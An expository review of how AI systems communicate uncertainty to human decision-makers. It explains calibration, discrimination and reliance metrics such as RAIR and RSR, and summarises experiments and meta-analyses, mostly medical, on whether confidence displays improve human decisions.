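# Conveying AI uncertainty to human decision-makers, from classifiers to generated text and code

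## What it means for an AI system to state its uncertainty

AI systems advise doctors on diagnoses, judges on the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and recruiters on which applicants to interview. A person usually makes the final decision, and the advice is sometimes wrong. Designers therefore often accompany the advice with an indication of how likely it is to be correct. They hope people will follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

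Suppose a family doctor photographs a dark patch on a patient's shoulder and uploads the picture to a classifier, a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed set. The screen shows "melanoma, 80%". The doctor can refer the patient to a specialist this week, take a tissue sample (a biopsy), or look again in three months. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) gave twelve dermatologists in Germany a similar display, which paired each image of a skin lesion with a neural network's verdict (melanoma or nevus, a benign mole) and the network's confidence in that verdict as a percentage.

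Now suppose the same doctor describes the patient to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and gets three paragraphs back. The first explains which features of the patch suggest melanoma, the second recommends a biopsy and a margin of skin to remove, and the third covers follow-up. Some of these claims may be right and others wrong. An "80%" at the end of this answer could mean the chance that every claim is true, the chance that the main diagnosis is right, or the share of claims that are true. The classifier's 80% is much easier to interpret because it can refer to only one claim.

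### Categorical and generative output

The classifier's "melanoma" is a categorical prediction, an output chosen from a fixed list. The three paragraphs are a generative output, which is text or code that a model composes and that may contain many claims or steps.

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes a generative model as a probability distribution, learned from data, over possible outputs for a given input, from which the system draws a sample. Classification is the special case where the possible outputs are just the labels. A two-label classifier's probability for "melanoma" is a statement about the patient, whereas a text generator's probability applies to one particular string of words. The same diagnosis can be worded in many ways, and a likely sentence may be false. Researchers have found several ways around this problem. The simplest is to ask the model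 to state its confidence as a number, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are mostly overconfident when they do so.

A confidence score is a number that the system attaches to an output to indicate how likely it is to be correct. For classifiers, it is usually the predicted probability of the most likely label, which is how Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) define it in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They presented it to participants as a frequency, stating how many times out of 10 the model is correct on individuals similar to the one shown.

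In a neural network this number typically comes from a formula called softmax. The network's last layer produces one raw value $z_i$ for each label, and softmax turns these values into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts raw values of 2.0 for melanoma and 0.6 for nevus into 0.80 for melanoma. This calculation does not compare the 0.80 with what happened to actual patients. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes softmax values as pseudo-probabilities. Further checking is needed to establish whether they can be called probabilities.

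### Calibration

The check is for calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being correct. If the classifier marks 100 images "80%", about 80 of those 100 verdicts should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

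where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score.

A calibrated probability is useful because people weigh errors differently. A doctor who thinks missing a melanoma is far worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy may want to act on a 10% risk, even though "benign" is then the much more likely label. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. He can apply that rule only if about 5 in 100 men with a stated risk of 5% have the cancer.

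With a finite number of cases nobody can check the equation at every value of $p$, since hardly any two images get exactly the same score. The usual workaround is to sort the cases into bins by their confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of these gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

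Here $n$ is the number of cases, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of cases in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ the share of those cases that the system got right, and $\text{conf}$ their average confidence. Suppose 1,000 skin images fall into two bins. The first holds 600 images with an average confidence of 0.95, and the classifier gets 540 right, an accuracy of 0.90. The second holds 400 images with an average confidence of 0.75, and it gets 260 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the stated confidence is off by seven percentage points on average.

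This is a crude summary. Taking absolute values hides whether the system is overconfident or underconfident, and the result depends on where the bins begin and end. Errors can also cancel inside a bin, so a classifier that is overconfident on dark skin and underconfident on light skin could get a perfect score of zero. Training a model to be calibrated in every such subgroup is possible in theory, but Hullman and colleagues consider the data requirements impractical once the number of labels is moderately large.

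Calibration also depends on where it is measured. Riley and colleagues describe a model for predicting breast cancer recurrence that was tested on new patients. Among patients it gave a 20% risk, the actual risk was somewhere between about 25% and 45%. The difference may have been due to chance, or the new patients may have differed from those used to develop the model. A doctor who sees only the 20% figure cannot tell whether it is too low.

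### Discrimination

A classifier that attaches "70%" to every image and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help a doctor decide which verdicts to doubt. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats. The model is calibrated but not very useful.

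This classifier lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity. In medicine, "discrimination" more often refers to separating sick patients from healthy ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Because this classifier always reports 70%, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Confidence scores that separate correct from incorrect outputs perfectly have an AUROC of 1.

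Confidence scores can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers and still mislead people. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who reports 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. The 99s identify every error, but anyone who takes "99%" at face value will be badly misled. This defect is easier to fix than a score that never varies, because given enough cases with known answers, an engineer can relabel "99%" as "almost certainly wrong", whereas relabelling a constant score adds no information about which answers are wrong.

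In the study by Maron and colleagues, the network's displayed confidence helped indicate which verdicts to doubt, but it was not the probability that a verdict was correct. It averaged 71.7% for correct verdicts and 34.8% for wrong ones. The more likely of two labels must have a probability of at least 50%, but Maron and colleagues had mapped the network's raw output onto a scale from 0% to 100%. If that mapping was linear, the average displayed confidence of 65% corresponds to a probability of about 82%, almost exactly the network's actual accuracy on these images. A dermatologist who read "65%" as a 65% chance of being right would have trusted the network too little.

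How well a confidence score needs to separate right answers from wrong ones depends on what people do with it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed results for language models on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it meant discarding about 28%. A person who double-checked the doubtful answers instead of discarding them would lose fewer correct ones, but much of that effort would go to checking answers that were already correct.

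### Chance and missing knowledge

An 80% can also arise for different reasons. Perhaps one in five patches that look like this one turn out to be harmless, and studying the photograph further would not reveal which. Or perhaps the training images included very few patches like it. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with heads and tails. The result of a coin toss is uncertain however much one knows about the coin. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary.

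Riley and colleagues give medical examples of uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to missing knowledge. If a patient's risk of dying within five years is 0.3, about 30 of 100 patients with the same characteristics will die in that time, and nobody can say whether this patient will be one of them. This uncertainty is due to chance and remains even if the 0.3 is exactly right. To illustrate missing knowledge, they built a model of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using the records of only 500 patients. It gave one person a risk of 0.24, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, so the true risk might be fairly low or very high. A version built from 40,830 patients gave far more stable estimates.

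The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses because they are reduced in different ways. If the doctor's 80% reflects chance, a colleague looking at the same photograph can do no better, but a different test, such as a biopsy, would help. If it reflects a gap in the training data, an experienced dermatologist might be able to make the diagnosis from the photograph. Hekler and Buettner (2026) make a similar distinction in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. They write that chance calls for managing the risk, while missing knowledge calls for more data, an expert's opinion or keeping the decision away from the machine. They also report that most clinical AI systems merge both kinds into one score, so the doctor can't tell them apart.

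Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty may not matter to someone who must decide immediately. It matters when one can wait, refuse to decide or find out more. They also show that an extra measurement can separate cases that looked inseparable without it, so uncertainty is irreducible only given the information at hand.

The two kinds of uncertainty are even harder to separate in language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the distinction to guide what an agent does next, treating an ambiguous request as a reason to ask the user what they meant and a missing fact as a reason to look it up or defer to someone else. *Position* (2025) argues that sorting all uncertainty into two categories creates conflicts and works poorly for such systems.

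### What a system can disclose

When people say an AI system is open about its uncertainty, they can mean at least three things: it reports its average accuracy, it states its confidence in the case at hand, or it gives a general warning about its limits.

DermaSensor, which sells a skin-cancer device cleared for use in the United States, publishes all three. Its *Innovative assessment for skin cancer* reports that, on average across clinical studies, the device flagged 96% of skin cancers, and that 97% of the lesions it did not flag were free of cancer. For each lesion it flags, the device shows a score from 1 to 10 that rises with the likelihood of malignancy. The company adds that the device supports clinical judgment and does not replace it, and DermaSensor's *Clinical Evidence Three Studies* warns that results from specialist melanoma practices may not reflect performance in primary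 care. The score ranks lesions usefully, but doctors need an explanation of what it means, because a 9 does not indicate a 90% chance of cancer. The same document reports that 39.6% of lesions that scored 8 to 10 were malignant, compared with 5.9% of those that scored 1 to 3.

Average accuracy helps a hospital decide whether to buy a system, and it may help a doctor decide how seriously to take it in general, but it can't identify the patients for whom the system is wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that high accuracy figures can raise people's trust in a system without helping them tell which cases deserve it. A general warning, like the notice under many chatbots that they can make mistakes, has the same weakness because it applies equally to every answer. Unlike these two, a confidence score can vary from patient to patient, but to be useful it has to be lower where the system is more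 likely to be wrong. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and prints "70%" on every image only repeats its average accuracy. Similarly, Yona and colleagues note that when a language model hedges every sentence, the hedges don't show which sentences to check.

Many systems do not disclose their confidence in individual cases. In the interview study *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Hekler and Buettner see a similar problem in large general-purpose models, which can move from a validated task to an unvalidated one with no change in tone.

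Does showing people how confident a system is in each case help them follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong? Do findings from experiments with single predictions, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, still hold when the system writes free text or code?

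## How to tell whether an uncertainty display works

Researchers judge an uncertainty display, such as a confidence score, by how much people say they trust the system, how often they follow its advice, or how often they reach the right answer. These measures can conflict, since a display that makes people trust a system more may also lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

### Trust, agreement and reliance

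Trust is the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is acting on its output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

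Questionnaires about trust predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Counting how often people follow the system's advice avoids this problem but doesn't show whether they were right to follow it. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use two such measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Someone who accepts all advice, right or wrong, gets the maximum on both. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*,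 reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported agreement fractions. They classify both fractions as measures of reliance but not of appropriate reliance.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues object to measuring appropriate reliance by counting how often people end up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They argue that this count includes cases where the system only confirmed what the person already thought. If a doctor and a classifier both correctly identify a melanoma, the doctor may not have relied on the classifier at all.

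Their solution is to ask for the person's own answer first, then show the advice, then allow a revision. They keep only the cases where the person and the system disagree and one of them is right, and calculate two shares. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the right advice}}{\text{all cases where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right}}$$

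Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse situation:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{all cases where the person was initially right and the advice was wrong}}$$

RSR is thus the share of wrong advice that people reject when their initial answer was right. It excludes cases where the person and the AI were both wrong, which many other studies count as overreliance if the person sticks with the shared mistake. A study of physicians in a later section reports both RAIR and RSR.

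Suppose a doctor judges 100 skin images as melanoma or benign, then sees a classifier's prediction for each and can revise. The classifier is right on 80 images and the doctor's first judgment is right on 70. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10, so they disagree on the other 30, where the classifier is right on 20 and the doctor on 10. The table shows what might happen with no uncertainty display and with two different displays, assuming the doctor reconsiders only the disagreements.

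| | No display | Persuasive display | Informative display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 20) | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Resists wrong advice (of 10) | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| RAIR | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| RSR | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 85% | 92% | 86% |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 80% | 84% |

The persuasive display makes the doctor follow the classifier more often, whether the classifier is right or wrong. Accuracy still rises slightly because the classifier is right in most disagreements. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the display helped a little and miss that the doctor now gives up six right answers out of ten instead of three.

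In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not help people reject wrong advice. Participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed advice was not detectably different for right and wrong advice, so the overall gain is not evidence that people became better at telling the two apart.

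Schemmer and colleagues got a somewhat more encouraging result when they asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave half of them AI advice with the influential words highlighted. The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the change in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people did not simply follow the AI more often, since RSR would then have dropped significantly. This is plausible but not certain, because the standard errors were about three percentage points and the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop. People with more trust had higher RAIR and lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people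 follow advice of any quality.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may anchor people to their own judgment and make them follow the AI less than they otherwise would. A doctor who sees the classifier's prediction together with the image may therefore behave differently from people in such a study.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

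A person can follow a system at a sensible overall rate and still do so in the wrong cases. In the example above, a doctor who knew which verdicts were right would follow the classifier in 20 of the 30 disagreements. A doctor who followed it in 20 picked at random would be right in about 17 of the 30, fewer than the 20 they would get right by always following it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the same AI recommendation and the same initial human judgment, and who chooses between the two answers as well as the information permits. Let $R$ be this decision-maker's expected score, $B$ the real person's score, and $R^m$ the best score anyone could get while following the AI as often as the real person does. Then

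$$R - B = (R - R^m) + (R^m - B).$$

The term $R - R^m$ is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The term $R^m - B$ is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. (The name refers to the person's ability to tell good advice from bad, as opposed to how well a confidence score does so.)

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than they should have, and the original researchers suspected that this was why explanations did not help. But in the new analysis, following the AI too often reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its recommendations on the wrong questions.

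A general warning can only change how often people follow a system, but a confidence score that varies from case to case could also reduce discrimination loss.

The framework also replaces the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is right. No one can reliably meet that standard in a single case with the information they have. Someone who follows advice with a 95% chance of being right has made a good decision even if the advice turns out to be wrong, but the usual definition counts that decision as an error. Judging by outcomes is simpler, though, and over many cases good decisions should lead to better scores.

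### Augmentation and synergy

Final accuracy needs to be compared with the accuracy of the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI also does better than the AI alone. In the table, the doctor using the classifier without an uncertainty display gets 79%, which is better than the doctor alone (70%) but worse than the classifier alone (80%), so there is augmentation but not synergy. With the informative display, the doctor gets 84% and achieves both.

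RAIR and RSR determine which of these happens. Let $CA$ be the number of cases where only the AI is right at first and $IA$ the number where only the person is. If nothing changes in the other cases, the person with AI beats the AI alone when

$$\text{RSR} \times IA > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times CA.$$

The left side is the number of AI errors the person avoids, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers the person rejects. Without a display, the doctor avoids 7 errors and rejects 8 correct answers, finishing one point below the classifier. Schemmer and colleagues present this inequality as the condition for synergy, but it only tests whether the result beats the AI alone. Beating the person alone requires a second condition, $\text{RAIR} \times CA > (1 - \text{RSR}) \times IA$, which matters when the person is better than the AI.

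Sometimes no display can produce synergy. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, and found that the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained very little by adding their own judgment to the AI's. In such a case, failing to beat the AI is not evidence against the display.

To find out whether an uncertainty display helps, an experiment has to compare people who see the AI's verdicts with the display against people who see the same verdicts without it. Augmentation and synergy don't isolate the display's contribution, because a doctor may improve by using a classifier's verdicts while ignoring the percentages next to them.

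### When a probability can change a decision

Even a perfectly calibrated probability is of no practical use if the person would do the same thing whatever it was. Take a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy on a patient whose probability of cancer is $p$. Let $C_{FN}$ be the harm of missing a cancer (a false negative) and $C_{FP}$ the harm of an unnecessary biopsy (a false positive). The expected harm of not doing the biopsy is $p \times C_{FN}$, and that of doing it is $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$. The biopsy is the better choice when the former is larger, which rearranges to

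$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This 10% risk threshold implies that the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor would do a biopsy whether the risk was 60% or 90%, so a display that distinguishes between the two may change how worried the doctor is without changing the decision.

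A two-label classifier could show a 5% and a 15% chance of malignancy as "benign, 95%" and "benign, 85%". The verdict is the same, but the doctor should do a biopsy only in the second case. An experiment that scored the doctor on agreement with correct verdicts would count most of those biopsies as failures to follow good advice, because most of the biopsied cases would be benign.

People also have different thresholds. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would choose a biopsy at a risk of 20% or more, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The man in Riley and colleagues' example, whose threshold was 5%, implicitly considers it 19 times as bad. At a risk of 10%, the second man should have a biopsy and the first should not, so a display that gives only a verdict, or only "high" and "low" risk, cannot serve both.

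Accuracy ignores these differences because it counts every error equally. Medical researchers often use net benefit instead, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by the odds at the threshold $p_t$:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have cancer and the risk threshold for biopsy is 10%. A doctor who uses a risk score does biopsies on 80 of the men with cancer and 270 of those without. The net benefit is 0.08 − 0.27 × 1/9 = 0.05, although only 71% of the decisions are correct. Doing no biopsies would be correct for 90% of the men but have a net benefit of zero. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes the related point that good calibration and discrimination alone do not establish that a model is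 useful for a clinical decision.

### Who is better when confidence is low?

In many settings, a person either accepts the system's answer or substitutes their own. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of its high-confidence cases and 65% of its low-confidence cases. If the two groups are the same size, it is right 80% of the time overall. A person sees the confidence scores, accepts the high-confidence answers and decides the other half alone.

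If the person is right on 60% of that half, overall accuracy is (95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5%, worse than leaving everything to the AI. If the person is right on 75% of it, overall accuracy is 85%. So even when people use this display as its designers intended, it raises accuracy only if they are right on more than 65% of those cases, which is the AI's own accuracy on them.

Combined accuracy rises only if the person is more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI's confidence is low, which the person's overall accuracy doesn't determine. Someone who is right 85% of the time on the high-confidence half and 60% on the rest averages 72.5%, and lowers the combined accuracy to 77.5%. Someone who is right 70% of the time on both halves is less accurate overall but raises it to 82.5%. It is far from guaranteed that people will do better than the AI on low-confidence cases, since a blurry photograph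 or an unusual lesion may be hard for both. The same arithmetic applies if the person orders another test or asks a colleague, with the accuracy of that alternative in place of the person's own.

The display could still help the first of these people in a weaker sense. If they insisted on deciding half the cases themselves and chose them at random, the combined accuracy would be about 76%. Using the confidence scores to choose raises this to 77.5%, because they take cases where their involvement does less damage. An experiment would correctly find that the display helps, even though the best policy would be to let the AI decide every case.

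### What experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which gives the difference in average performance in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

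On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with that better performer, people with AI did worse on decision tasks, in which they chose from a set of options or gave a number (g = −0.27), and better on creation tasks, such as writing text (g = 0.19). The gain on creation tasks was based on only 34 results and was not statistically significant, although the difference between the two kinds of task was.

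The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered more. The combination did better than either alone when people were the better performers (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the included studies used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on fake hotel reviews, still below the AI alone, and from 81% to 90% on bird photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This explanation fits the example of the two halves, though the averages alone cannot confirm it.

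Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to synergy or augmentation. Average synergy was −0.12 in the 101 results where people saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 in the 269 where they did not. Average augmentation was slightly lower when people saw it (0.59) than when they did not (0.66). Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of explanations, and suggest that researchers might focus less on confidence and explanations and more on task type, the relative ability of humans and AI, and how they divide the work.

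That advice goes further than the evidence on confidence displays. Results varied widely, and 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflected differences beyond sampling error. The near-zero average could mean that displays did nothing, or that they helped people who are better than the AI on its low-confidence cases and hurt people who are not. The analysis recorded only whether an experiment showed confidence, not whether the scores were calibrated, separated correct outputs from errors well, or could have changed a decision.

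The comparison is also mostly between different studies, and those that showed confidence may have used harder tasks, weaker AI or different participants. Showing and hiding the scores within the same task, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy did in 2020, gives much better evidence of their effect. Confidence is also not among the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues marked as preregistered, meaning that they had committed to examining them before they began the analysis. Neither is relative ability, which produced one of their strongest findings, so this is a reason for caution about both.

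Still, the null result is informative. If adding a confidence score reliably produced large gains across tasks and people, they would probably have shown up in 101 results, so designers shouldn't assume that adding a score will help. Raees and Papangelis also list showing AI uncertainty among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, but they base this on a single study.

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the numbers. As of October 26, 2026, the new analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The first figure may be somewhat too high,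 since smaller experiments reported larger effects. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall in the second to −0.20.

The synergy figure comes from 171 results in 54 experiments, because fewer than one in ten results included the AI's performance alone. Without that measurement, a study can show that people do better with AI, but not whether they would have done better still by accepting its answers unchanged. The experiments that measured it may also be unrepresentative.

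*AutoAnalysis* reports no result for confidence displays, so it doesn't affect the 2024 finding about them. It does report that people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in 2024. But this too is a comparison between studies, and an explanation is not a statement of uncertainty. The persistent shortfall in synergy means that people working with generative AI often lose correct answers or good work that they or the AI would have produced alone. Better information about when to follow the AI might prevent some of these losses, but *AutoAnalysis* did not test whether a confidence display provides it.

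## A confidence score beside a single prediction

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tested whether people use an AI system's confidence score and whether it makes their decisions more accurate. They showed 72 people recruited online eight facts about someone in the 1994 United States census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. For each case, participants first answered alone, saw the AI's information, chose between their own answer and the AI's, and found out which was right. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

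Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence. The researchers picked cases spread evenly across confidence levels from 50% to 100%, which made uncertain cases more common than usual. On these cases, the AI was right 75% of the time and people on their own 65%.

People who did not see the scores switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw them switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, while scores below 80% made little difference. The same happened when participants had to decide whether to hand a case over without seeing the AI's answer. So people used the scores, but seeing them did not significantly change their final accuracy.

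### Why accuracy did not rise

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. On average, participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, even in the lowest band, from 50% to 60%, where the AI should have been right only about 55% of the time because its scores were well calibrated. The gap was smaller at low confidence. At high confidence, participants and the AI mostly agreed already, so being more willing to switch to the AI's answer changed few of their answers. This is the two-halves example from the previous section, with a person who does worse than the AI on the uncertain half.

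The researchers also had some participants work with a model that ignored marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. These participants knew they had information the model lacked, but this made no significant difference to how often they switched. However, the restricted model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on ordinary cases), so the extra fact gave people little advantage. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each combination of conditions, and could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

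*Why not both?* (2025) comes closer to testing the explanation. It used the same census data with 112 participants, but included equal numbers of cases where the person and the model were both likely to be sure, both likely to be unsure, or only one was likely to be sure. The model was again right on 75% of cases. Participants who saw its confidence ended with accuracy significantly above 75%, while those who saw only its predictions did not.

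This fits the idea that scores help when people and the AI find different cases hard, but it is weak evidence that the scores themselves helped. The study compared each group with a fixed 75% rather than with the other groups, and two of the three groups that saw confidence scores were already more accurate before getting any help. Accuracy rose significantly on cases where people were unsure and the model was sure, but this also happened in the group that saw no scores. Those participants may have taken advice when they felt unsure.

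### Better and worse classifiers

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 people to sort 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, one worse than people at this task, one about as good, and one better. After giving a first answer, about half the participants saw the 16 categories shaded green, with darker shades for higher classifier confidence. The others saw only the classifier's top choice. Everyone then gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct.

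Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, had no significant effect with the middle one, and lowered the odds by 23% with the worst. Because these are changes in odds, the changes in accuracy are smaller. Someone who would be right 80% of the time without seeing confidence would be right about 82% of the time when shown it with the best classifier, and about 75.5% with the worst.

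Showing confidence also raised the odds of switching by 56% with the worst classifier and lowered them by 30% with the best, the opposite of what one might hope. Since accuracy with the best classifier still improved, people must have become more selective about when to switch. The researchers suggest that a low score gave participants a reason to keep an answer they were already sure of.

The researchers suspect that the worst classifier's scores misled people because it had the largest calibration error. That is plausible, but accuracy and calibration varied together across the three classifiers, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Besides confidence scores, the shaded display showed the classifier's second and third choices, which could have helped people if one of them was right or drawn them towards more wrong answers if neither was.

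### Percentages, frequencies and first judgments

The wording of a score may affect whether people use it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge 15 skin images, three of melanoma and twelve of harmless moles. Participants then saw the predictions of a classifier that was right on 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence score, one saw the raw percentage, and one saw a percentage corrected for calibration. The last group saw the corrected score as a count: of 100 similar images, the AI would label 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign.

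Only this last group switched more often when the AI's confidence was higher. The two percentage formats had no such detectable effect, even though one of them contained the same information as the count. Participants did not say they understood the count better. Zhang and colleagues had also expressed confidence as a count. But percentages can work too. In *Why not both?*, people who saw a percentage and nothing else about the model's reliability said they relied on the model about 19% more when it was confident.

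No confidence format reduced overreliance. When the classifier was wrong and the person had been right at first, people switched to the wrong answer in 46 of 86 cases. The rate was 44% with no confidence shown and between 50% and 61% in the other groups. With so few cases, these differences are well within what chance would produce.

The three images that the classifier got wrong may explain why. Its raw confidence was 94% on the first, where 86% of participants were initially right, and 82% on the second, where 74% were. On the third, its confidence was 64%, but 88% of participants initially made the same mistake. So 80 of the 86 cases in which a participant was initially right and the AI was wrong came from the two images with high scores. Someone who used the score as intended would have followed the AI on those two. Changing the score's format cannot fix this failure of discrimination,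 because the score itself did not separate these errors from correct predictions.

Whether people changed their answers also depended on their first judgments. Participants initially called 59% of the images cancer, although only 20% were, and 91% of their initial errors were false alarms. They were less likely to change a first answer of "cancer" than one of "benign", which would make sense if they thought missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm. They also switched less when they were more confident in their first answer.

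When the AI agreed with participants, they changed their answer in only 6 of 375 cases. Agreement normally made participants more confident even when both they and the AI were wrong. In those cases, confidence rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale in the group that saw no scores, but fell by 2.5 points in the group that saw counts. A doctor who is less sure of a mistake they share with the AI might ask for another opinion.

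### Learning what a score means

People may be able to correct for a badly calibrated confidence score if they see often enough whether the AI's predictions were right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied this with 200 participants. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's prediction of the most common colour and its confidence score, and then judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

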